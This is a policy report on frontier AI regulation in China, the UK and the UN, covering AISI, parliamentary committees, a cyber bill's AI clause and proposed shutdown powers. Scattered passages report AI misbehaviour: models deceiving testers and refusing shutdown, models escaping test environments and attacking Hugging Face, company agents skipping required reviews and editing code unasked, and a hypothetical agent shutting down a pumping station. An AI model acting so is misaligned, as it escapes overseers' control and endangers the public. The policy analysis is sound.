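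| Text | Date | Status | What it covers on loss of control or weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | August 2023 | Binding | No specific duty |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Binding | Nothing |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Binding | A general commitment by the state to monitor AI risks |
| Policy on agents | May 2026 | Policy | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents |
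| Rules on human-like services | July 2026 | Binding | The draft dealt with emotional dependence and self-harm |
| Safety framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Deception, refusal to shut down, autonomous cyber attacks |
| Standard for agent safety | In drafting | Would be binding | Not settled |

### What Chinese companies have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to red-team their models, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about how their models work and support research on frontier safety. The commitments resemble those that companies made to the White House in 2023 and have similar weaknesses, since no outsider checks whether the signatories keep them.

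A frontier safety policy is more demanding, because in it a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for and the protections it will add if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but none from mainland China. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a risk management framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets thresholds for cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but the large commercial developers have not committed themselves to it.

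Chinese companies may test for these dangers without saying so. But outsiders can hold a developer to a published policy, and the leading Chinese companies are behind their American rivals in publishing them.

### Is China moving towards frontier safety?

Those who think so can point to a steady change in official texts. In two years TC260 went from discussing machines seeking power as a hypothetical, in a single paragraph, to describing models that had already deceived their testers. Senior officials now talk in similar terms. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong of the CAC called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Tse argues that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Chinese regulators have also shown that they can delay products. In 2023 companies held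 back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules.

The opposing view is that China's rules should be judged by what a company can be punished for. The published cases concern labels, missing assessments and personal data. The required tests of chatbots mostly concern political content and discrimination. Even framework 3.0 is not mainly about catastrophe. OhmyNews notes that the framework's long list of risks includes threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. TC260 also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off the supply of chips and software. The framework's opening principles put promoting innovation first, and make preventing risk the starting point and aim of governance.

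The sceptics describe the current law more accurately. Every Chinese text that deals seriously with loss of control is guidance, policy or a draft, and guidance does not always become a requirement. For example, the 2025 national standard for chatbots dropped TC260's earlier advice on tests for self-copying, malware and weapons.

The mandatory standard for agents could change this. China's labelling rules also came with a mandatory standard, and the CAC had published a batch of cases on missing labels by 12 February 2026, less than six months after the rules took effect. China could begin penalising failures to control agents just as quickly. The standard's value for frontier safety would depend heavily on its scope. If it covers only agents that customers can use, it will not cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. And because it concerns agents, it may do little about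 a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon.

China's security ministry may push in a different direction. In September the minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. That concern gives China a reason to strengthen its defences and to want equally capable models of its own, but not necessarily to restrain its developers.

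### The comprehensive AI law

China has no general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, listed a draft in its annual legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan. In March 2026, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most laws, promised only "further research" on AI legislation, according to *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026). Nick Chan, a lawyer and deputy to the congress, told Cao and Jiang that a law would provide consistent standards, but that court cases had shown AI development should not be overly restricted.

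In its May 2026 plan, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". But none of the 14 draft laws it scheduled for submission to the Standing Committee was about AI, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, repeated the promise to speed up legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that he described a basic law accompanied by narrower legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Scholars at Zhejiang University had published their own proposed text in October.

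Three days after Wang spoke, the Standing Committee ended a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica. Its only AI measure was ratifying the agreement that sets up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The committee usually reads a bill two or three times over several months before voting on it, so a general AI law is very unlikely before 2027. Wang also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. If legislators take that phrase to include training and internal testing, Chinese law would for the first time place general safety duties on models that the public never uses.

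## The United Kingdom from 2023 to 2025: a safety institute without a law

### The white paper of March 2023

British ministers set out their policy on AI on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. They published it as a white paper, the kind of policy document that often precedes a bill, but in this one they explained why they did not want a bill yet. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) contains five principles for anyone who develops or uses AI:

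- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

The principles had no legal force. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply them, each in its own field, and ruled out a new AI regulator. Ministers expected to require regulators to "have due regard" to the principles later, but said they would drop that plan if regulators managed well without it. The duty would not have applied to AI companies.

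The main argument was that risk depends on how people use a model. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, pointed out that a chatbot summarising a long article poses very different risks from the same technology giving medical advice. A single rule would probably be too strict for the first use or too lax for the second, and regulators who know each field are better placed to judge the risks. Ministers also feared that rigid laws would hold back companies and go out of date. Britain had left the European Union, so it could write lighter rules than its neighbours and try to attract AI companies with them.

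Like the Trump administration's later reliance on existing agencies, this approach left no regulator responsible for a general model that was still in training.

### Sunak's change of course

On 24 May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Six days later all three executives signed the public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

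Sunak announced in early June that Britain would host an AI safety summit, which met at Bletchley Park that November. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June, 75 days after the white paper, he said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He proposed no regulation, but announced that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety.

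The body that would use this access had begun in April as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million from the government to build up Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage people to adopt safe models. Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, became its head in June. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and on 2 November, the last day of the summit, they made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), whose main job was to test AI. The work on British capabilities and on AI in public services went back to the science department.

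Over the same months ministers disbanded two groups of outside advisers with a broader interest in AI's benefits, the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. On 28 November Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, that the members' terms had ended and that quarterly meetings were too slow for the subject. In the transcript, *Large language models* (2023), he also conceded that the government's emphasis had shifted towards safety after the white paper, but maintained that the paper's content had never neglected safety.

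AISI received £35.5 million of the original £100 million for the financial year 2023–24, and the remaining £64.5 million was for 2024–25. Ministers promised roughly the same amount as in 2024–25 every year until the end of the decade, about £400 million in all, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. They said no other country was spending as much on AI safety.

The law did not change. In August 2023 a committee of the House of Commons, the elected chamber, had asked for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill". The King's Speech, which lists the government's bills for the coming session, came on 7 November, five days after AISI's launch. It contained no such bill, as Wired-Gov's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023) noted. Sunak had argued in October that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. On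 this view, AISI had to come first because ministers needed its research to legislate well.

### How the institute works

The taskforce's researchers became AISI's first staff. Its leaders then recruited heavily from universities and leading AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. AISI also draws on the intelligence and defence agencies. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon may require secret knowledge of how such weapons work, which companies cannot easily get elsewhere.

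The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for testing:

- **Misuse:** whether a model makes it easier to commit cybercrime, develop biological or chemical weapons, or run large disinformation campaigns.
- **Effects on society:** manipulation, loss of privacy, bias and harm to democracy. AISI would study some of these after release, using data on how people use the models.
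- **Safeguards:** how well a system's protections hold up, from attacks on the whole system to close examination of a single part.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself, resist human attempts to intervene, or help to build more powerful systems.

The scope was broad enough to include open-weight models, and even specialised systems if they could do serious harm. The White House pledges of July 2023 had largely left out both.

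AISI published its first test results in May 2024, on five unnamed models. Several could answer questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctoral training. Some solved hacking exercises written for secondary school pupils but struggled with those for university students. The testers used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of all five models. Later that year, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

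AISI's tests have no pass mark, and it does not certify any model as safe, partly because testers can underestimate what a model is able to do. It also takes no responsibility for release decisions. A company can release a model even if AISI finds problems with it, whereas Chinese officials can hold back a chatbot's public release.

Access depends on the companies' goodwill. The promise of June 2023 set no deadline and did not specify how much of a model the testers would see. Ministers wrote in AISI's founding document only that they would "seek" the same access for the new institute. Camrose told the Lords committee in November that the largest laboratories had all agreed to hand over their models for evaluation. His list included Mistral, which is French. Most of the others were American, and none was Chinese.

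AISI cannot compel a company to cooperate. Ministers created it inside a government department, without a statute, and Parliament has never given it the power to demand a model or a document, or to fine anyone who refuses. When a bishop on the Lords committee asked what sanction a company would face for declining the government's safety suggestions, Camrose replied that the company might be breaking an existing rule. If it was not, he said, the refusal would be evidence of a need to regulate quickly.

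Lizzie Greenhalgh, an official who appeared with him, defended this arrangement much as the White House had defended its pledges, saying that companies could begin at once. She added that the government had not ruled out a law. But the threat of a law works only if companies believe ministers will pass one.

### Two committees, two complaints

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI*, which supported the white paper and praised the summit but concluded that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist and former member of the AI Council, told the committee that work on skills and on help for disrupted industries was slipping. Others argued that safety would also suffer, because people learn the skills it requires by building commercial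 models, and a country without an AI industry would lose those skills.

Hogarth answered that the national security risks were urgent and had to come first. The government's chief scientific adviser, Dame Angela McLean, said that its work was still balanced even if its public language was not. The spending partly supports her. Ministers promised £900 million for public computing in March 2023 and another £500 million that November, 14 times the taskforce's initial funding. The committee was on firmer ground about attention, as its survey of regulators suggests. The white paper's whole approach relied on these bodies, and their staffing varied enormously:

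| Regulator | Data and machine learning specialists | Specialists in AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (communications) | 60 | None dedicated to it |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 2 | 1.5 |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | None | None |

The white paper had also promised central teams to coordinate the regulators. By late 2023 these teams had 23 staff, and regulators told the committee they did not know how the teams would work. The government later announced £10 million to help regulators deal with AI, which the Commons committee called "clearly insufficient".

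In its report, the Lords committee considered fears of human extinction exaggerated, but took seriously what it called catastrophic risk, meaning more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and damage worth tens of billions of pounds. It thought such a disaster unlikely within three years but could not rule one out. It therefore wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, and called it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. It also opposed extensive legislation aimed only at language models, because it thought the technology was too new. These two positions are hard to combine, since tests are mandatory only if a law requires them. A short law about testing might have satisfied both.

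The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) on 28 May, during a general election campaign. It urged the next government to be ready to legislate if existing powers and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. The committee also raised reports that AISI was having trouble getting companies' models before release, which it said would be "a major concern" if accurate. According to National Technology's *MPs say government must 'fundamentally change' the way it thinks about AI*, the members wanted the government to identify any developer that refused access. Camrose had said ministers would need to regulate quickly in this situation, but with an election weeks away they could not have passed a law.

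### Labour's promise

The Labour Party, led by Keir Starmer, won the election on 4 July 2024. Its manifesto had promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that month but did not list an AI bill.

In November, Peter Kyle, the new science secretary, said that he would legislate the following year to give the companies' voluntary testing agreements legal force, and that he would make AISI independent of the government. The plan was narrow: it would have left most British AI businesses alone and, as he described it, did not include a licence to build or sell models. It would still have fixed the largest weakness in AISI's position by legally obliging companies to honour their testing agreements.

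The government restated the plan in January 2025 in its reply to the Commons committee. It agreed that Britain needed a law specifically on AI and said that it would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers (*UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 17 January 2025). The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, launched on 13 January, soon mattered more than the proposed law.

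Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit for Sunak, wrote the plan. The government agreed to take forward all 50 of its recommendations, some only in part. They included a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030 and "AI growth zones", where data centres would get faster planning permission and better access to electricity. Clifford supported continued funding for AISI. He also recommended that every regulator report each year on how it had helped AI to grow in its field. This gave regulators the task of promoting AI less than two years after Sunak's ministers had asked them to control its risks.

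Newspapers reported in February that ministers had delayed the bill, and in June that it would take at least another year because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Liz Kendall replaced him in September. By the end of 2025 the government had published neither a bill nor the consultation.

### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study crimes such as fraud and the creation of child abuse images.

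The founding document had listed bias and discrimination among AISI's priorities, so the change narrowed its scope. The rest of its work changed less than the new name suggests. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. Its researchers continued to study how models persuade people, and in July 2025 AISI and its partners launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The institute still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is close to its original purpose.

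### Why the bill did not come

Ministers presented the new name partly as a response to a changing threat. Models were getting better at hacking, and a government has good reason to prioritise such risks, although AISI had been testing for them since 2023. The changing threat might explain the new name, but it can't explain why there was still no bill, because more dangerous models strengthen the case for compulsory testing.

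Economic growth is a better explanation. Labour had promised to revive a slow economy, and Kyle wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. His proposed duties would have applied directly to very few firms, so they were unlikely to burden the start-ups that ministers often spoke of helping. The concern about growth makes more sense if it was about the large American companies, because the government wanted their data centres, their technology and their cooperation with AISI. On the day it renamed AISI, the government also signed a non-binding agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services, and it made a similar one with OpenAI in July.

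Relations with Washington are the explanation that best fits the timing. British ministers were still promising a consultation three days before Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation of AI at the Paris summit, where Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration. Kyle renamed the institute three days later. The February reports said that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the new administration. Britain was also trying to avoid American tariffs that year. In September, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed a technology agreement, and American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain.

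All this evidence is circumstantial. The government continued to say that it intended to legislate. It also faced opposition from musicians, publishers and many members of the Lords to its proposals on the use of copyrighted work to train AI, and any AI bill would have given them another chance to amend the law. That may explain why Kyle wanted to settle both subjects together. But a short bill on testing had been government policy before the copyright dispute peaked, and ministers chose to make it part of a larger and slower one. Washington's hostility to regulation and the hope of American investment probably both influenced that choice. The two are difficult to separate because the companies the law would have covered were largely the ones Britain was asking to invest.

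## The United Kingdom in 2026: from voluntary testing towards legal powers

British ministers began 2026 without the AI bill that Labour had promised, and they spoke mainly about getting people to use AI. After the New Delhi summit in February, Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, told a parliamentary committee that Britain would benefit only if people trusted AI enough to adopt it, according to a transcript from UK Parliament. By the end of November, a new prime minister was warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. MPs were debating a legal power aimed at AI agents, but AISI still had no legal right to test a model.

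### Growth and dependence on America

On 8 July, a week before the attack on Hugging Face became public, three ministers answered questions about growth from the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records Narayan saying that Britain would not spend large sums of public money on building its own frontier language model. It would instead back a few fields in which it was already strong, such as drug discovery and computer vision, and put most of its effort into spreading AI through the economy. Blair McDougall, the minister for small businesses, admitted that adoption so far was "often quite widespread but quite shallow", partly because people did not trust the technology.

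Countries that do not build frontier models depend on others for access to them. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, pointed out that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks". He did not name the models, but American export controls had restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for 18 days in June. In July, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned in its *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain risked losing access to critical technology "at the whim of its partners".

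It is unclear whether AISI's testers lost access during those 18 days. The controls, as worded, also covered British officials, but AISI had reported on its tests of Mythos 5 by early August, so any interruption was probably short. Still, the episode exposed a weakness in voluntary testing that British ministers had not planned for. A company's own government can forbid it from letting AISI examine its model, even if the company is willing.

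In answer to Byrne, Narayan proposed building Britain's bargaining power in three steps. Britain would first secure enough of what it could not make, and he said he had negotiated for 100,000 advanced chips to come to the country. It would then buy from more than one supplier, and finally design some chips and specialised models at home. This might make Britain harder to cut off in five years. But it would not give AISI a right to see anyone's model, and a British law could not fully provide that right if the US government refused to let the model leave the United States.

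### A new government and the summer's incidents

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. His team had reportedly been worried about an approach to AI centred on American companies, as Byrne reminded Narayan at the hearing. Burnham promoted Narayan to attend Cabinet as minister for AI, but later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" that the post was needed. He also broke up the science department, which had been in charge of AI policy. Narayan then worked from the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department, while the culture department took over the government's main cyber security bill.

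Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September, seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether ministers still thought companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and how confident they were in the companies' own tests. She also objected to Matt Clifford's new job. Clifford, who wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". Her concern applies to testing as well as research grants, because a government that relies on companies' goodwill has reason to keep some distance from their lobbyists.

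Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, asked for legislation. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* explained that existing British laws apply mainly once an AI system is in use, which leaves responsibility with the user and not the designer. No regulator can test a system before release or block one it considers too dangerous. The committee wanted a bill covering all kinds of AI, with heavier duties for riskier systems, and a single AI regulator to enforce it. Such a bill would have been much broader than Labour's original plan for a few frontier companies.

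On 12 October ministers took a smaller step, announcing that they would explore strengthening a cyber security bill already in Parliament. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) presented this as part of a wider set of measures. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond when an autonomous agent caused an incident, and the government would look at how organisations could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the budget would give AISI another £120 million, nearly twice what ministers had allotted it for 2024–25, and provide £100 million for a laboratory that would use AI to detect biological threats.

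### The AI clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates rules from 2018 that require the most critical services, such as energy, water and health care, to protect their computer systems. It extends the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These bodies would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that neglected their defences would face larger fines.

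The bill was not written with chatbots or agents in mind. In August Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, tabled an amendment to find out whether its definition of a "relevant digital service" included large language models, according to UK Parliament's list of amendments. Lord Tarassenko went further after the Hugging Face attack and proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI. Lord Birt wanted one Office for Cyber Resilience to replace a patchwork of regulators, since the bill covered only 12 sectors of national infrastructure. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reported that the government was resisting a single regulator. The government had also proposed 64 amendments of its own.

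On 19 October the government tabled its clause on AI. The stated purpose was to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and then set the details through secondary legislation (rules made under an Act, which Parliament examines less closely than a bill), according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

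Commentators have described the clause's scope very differently. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. In Smith's account, officials could inspect these companies, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The clause would cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company or a data centre used its model, even an open-weight one. Jack Miller of the technology company HelmGuard, writing for LBC in *Cyber security*, described a much narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

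These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Smith mostly describes which companies the government could reach, while Miller describes when it could act. The words Miller quotes from the clause require that there has been an incident and that an agent has escaped its operator's oversight or control. The bill as a whole concerns essential services and their suppliers, so a foreign developer could face an investigation, but apparently only because something had gone wrong in a system the bill covers. Smith's word "regulate" suggests a general supervision of AI companies that this condition does not support. But Smith is probably right that the discretion is wide, since ministers would settle so much of the detail afterwards.

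A British water company might use an agent, built on an American model, to schedule its repairs. If the agent exceeded its instructions and shut down a pumping station, officials could use the clause to find out what happened. According to Smith, they could demand answers and tests from the American developer as well as the water company. If an engineer stopped the agent just in time, there would be no incident and the clause would not apply. Miller notes that reporting such a near miss would be voluntary. If a criminal used an AI tool to attack the pumping station, the bill's ordinary reporting rules would apply, but the clause would not, because nobody would have lost control of an agent.

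The clause would not allow officials to examine a new model before its release merely because it was powerful. It probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack either, unless the attack had disrupted a service that the bill covers. Miller's main complaint is that the condition assumes a company had oversight to lose. HelmGuard found its own agents skipping required reviews and changing colleagues' code without being asked. The government also had trouble explaining what the clause would cover. When Onwurah asked for an example in the Commons, the minister replied that he might have to write to her.

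Smith also objected that peers had too little time to scrutinise the clause. The government introduced it at the last stage in the Lords where they could make substantial changes, which left them about a week to consider it. Smith warned that new rules could make foreign companies slower to offer their models in Britain, and cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the United States. But Britain had no law on frontier AI in the period, so something else, perhaps data protection law or the companies' own commercial plans, must explain most of these decisions.

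The Lords accepted a clause on agents, and the bill went back to the Commons, where MPs debated it in late November. It was not yet law on 30 November, when the government promised a further amendment.

### A shutdown power and a ban

Some MPs had wanted the same bill to do far more. In May, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, proposed an emergency power to shut down data centres or particular AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Eleven MPs supported it, including John McDonnell, on the left of the Labour Party, and Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative. Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, also supported it.

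Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes how the amendment would work. Data centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment and practise using it regularly. The government would give an operator as much notice as possible before acting, and the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. The data centre could resume only once it had fixed the problem and set up monitoring. The government did not endorse the plan.

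Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, argued that the power would help if someone used British data centres for cyber attacks or tried to develop superintelligence on British soil. But the power would apply only within Britain, and Narayan told the July hearing that the United States has 75% of the world's data centre capacity and that Britain "barely features". It could not stop an agent running in an American data centre or recall an open-weight model that people had already copied abroad. It would be more useful for stopping an attack launched from inside the country. Even then, an operator would need to identify the right machines quickly, which may be why the amendment required practice.

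An individual member's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would act earlier, by banning the most dangerous systems instead of switching them off. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes it as the latest in a series of private members' bills on controlling AI. Such bills rarely become law unless the government gives them time in Parliament. The ban would also be hard to apply in practice, because it depends partly on a system's capabilities, which a developer might learn only after building it.

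### Ten gaps and a separate regulator

Byrne's committee, which had taken on innovation and science when the departments changed, published the fullest plan for British regulation on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) begins with an economic argument. Using the top of a range of estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the committee calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion to British output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. At the bottom of the range, the annual gain would be about £12 billion. The committee argued that Britain would get the benefit only if people trusted AI, and that the summer's incidents had damaged that trust. Narayan had made much the same point about trust in February, but the committee concluded from it that Britain needed a law.

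Developers told the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but the evidence showed that companies used different thresholds for what was unsafe and judged for themselves whether they had met them. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. The committee identified ten gaps. SCL describes the remedies more fully, and the table combines the two accounts.

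| What Britain lacks | What the committee proposes |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and thresholds for risk | Ministers set the limits, using technical evidence from AISI |
| Legal powers to get access to models | Developers of high-risk systems must give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| Independent checks of companies' safety claims | A regulator can require them |
| Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | The regulator can pause high-risk training and tests |
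| Safety evidence before release | Mandatory assessments under independent scrutiny, repeated after a material change |
| Compulsory incident reports | Companies must report incidents and near misses |
| Power to stop a dangerous system | The regulator can delay or prohibit deployment, or suspend a service |
| Safeguards for releases that no one can reverse | Stronger protection before developers publish a model's weights |
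| Clear liability and redress | The law settles who is responsible along the supply chain and how victims can seek a remedy |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for employees who raise concerns |

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session to create these powers. The bill would leave AISI as a scientific body and set up a separate regulator. One reason for separating them is that AISI has relied on voluntary cooperation, and its researchers may learn less from a developer that expects the same people to fine it. A regulator must also be ready to act against a company that does not want to cooperate. Separation would also keep scientific advice apart from political decisions. AISI would advise on how dangerous a model was, ministers would decide how much danger was acceptable, and the regulator would enforce their decision. However,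 the regulator would need its own experts or depend on AISI's, and companies already compete hard for both.

The proposal differs most from the cyber bill in its power over training and internal tests. That power would cover internal work such as the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The near-miss rule would also cover the water company case, in which an engineer stopped the agent in time.

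Such a regulator's power would be limited because, as the committee acknowledges, most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies beyond the reach of British law. It could order a pause at a laboratory in London but could not inspect one in San Francisco. It could still require companies to provide safety evidence before selling in Britain, much as Australia plans to require independent evaluation.

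The committee does not expect one law to deal with all of this. It recommends combining specific rules for known dangers with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for people affected by AI, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A general duty can cover dangers nobody has listed in advance, but companies would find it harder to know whether they had complied.

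### AISI's letter and the prime minister's warning

On 30 November, Burnham appeared for the first time before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons committees question the prime minister. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, had suffered a cyber attack the week before. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Payments were continuing, and investigators had found no evidence that personal data had been stolen.

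He then read from a letter that AISI had sent him over the weekend, which the government published the same day. AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this was accelerating. It said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, AISI also wrote "We believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to oversee and control them.

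The letter also explains why AISI was worried despite its uncertainty. Signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, and there was no reliable evidence that today's safety methods would work on substantially more powerful systems, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report. If both points are correct, waiting for clear proof of danger would be a poor strategy, because by then people might be less able to respond.

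Burnham was less cautious than his advisers. He told the committee, "We're at the tipping point", whereas AISI had said only that control could fall behind on the present course. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI.

He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and called for international agreement on four "guardrails". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them:

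- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The guardrails on reporting and independent checks closely match gaps that Byrne's committee had found in British law. But Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, which AISI already provided. His announcements that day did not include the committee's bill or its regulator. He did promise to pass the cyber bill, but it would not have applied directly to the attack on the pensions department, because its new rules did not cover government services. The further amendment would commit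 ministers only to review whether to include them.

The four guardrails are to form the basis of a "Manchester Compact", which Burnham hopes to agree in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. AISI is to publish details of possible international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot penalise a member or a company. The compact would therefore need national laws to create any legal duty.

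Burnham said that waiting for the leaders' summit in November 2027 would be too late. Byrne's committee had asked ministers to publish their negotiating aims within three months, by mid-February, and to include common rules on access to models, safety assessments, incident reports and high-risk releases. It also insisted that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

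## The United Nations: debates, a scientific panel and calls for a new institution

The G20, where Andy Burnham hopes to agree his Manchester Compact, leaves out most of the world's countries. Most of the United Nations' 193 member states have no frontier developer, no institute that can test a model and little influence over the companies that build models. The UN is the natural place for these countries to raise the subject of frontier AI, but it has fewer ways to make a company do anything than the American, Chinese or British governments have.

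### What the UN can and cannot do

The UN Security Council is responsible for international peace and security. It has 15 members and can adopt decisions that every UN member state must carry out. A decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the UK and the United States) can veto it. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so their governments could block a binding decision about them.

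The Security Council's decisions bind states, not companies, though a state may have to pass a law to comply. In 2004 the Council required every country to adopt laws against helping terrorists and other private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could in principle also require every country to make AI developers test whether their models could help someone obtain such weapons. National regulators would then enforce the requirement on developers, and a government that did nothing could face sanctions unless a permanent member vetoed them.

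Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, but the Assembly's resolutions on policy are recommendations. The Assembly can create and fund bodies and open a treaty for signature, though a treaty binds only the states that join it.

### The Council's first meeting on AI

Britain held the UN Security Council's rotating presidency in July 2023 and made a meeting on AI one of its "signature events", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. Britain chose the subject as part of the campaign that led to the Bletchley summit. Its note to the other members invited them to exchange views on 18 July, with no decision planned.

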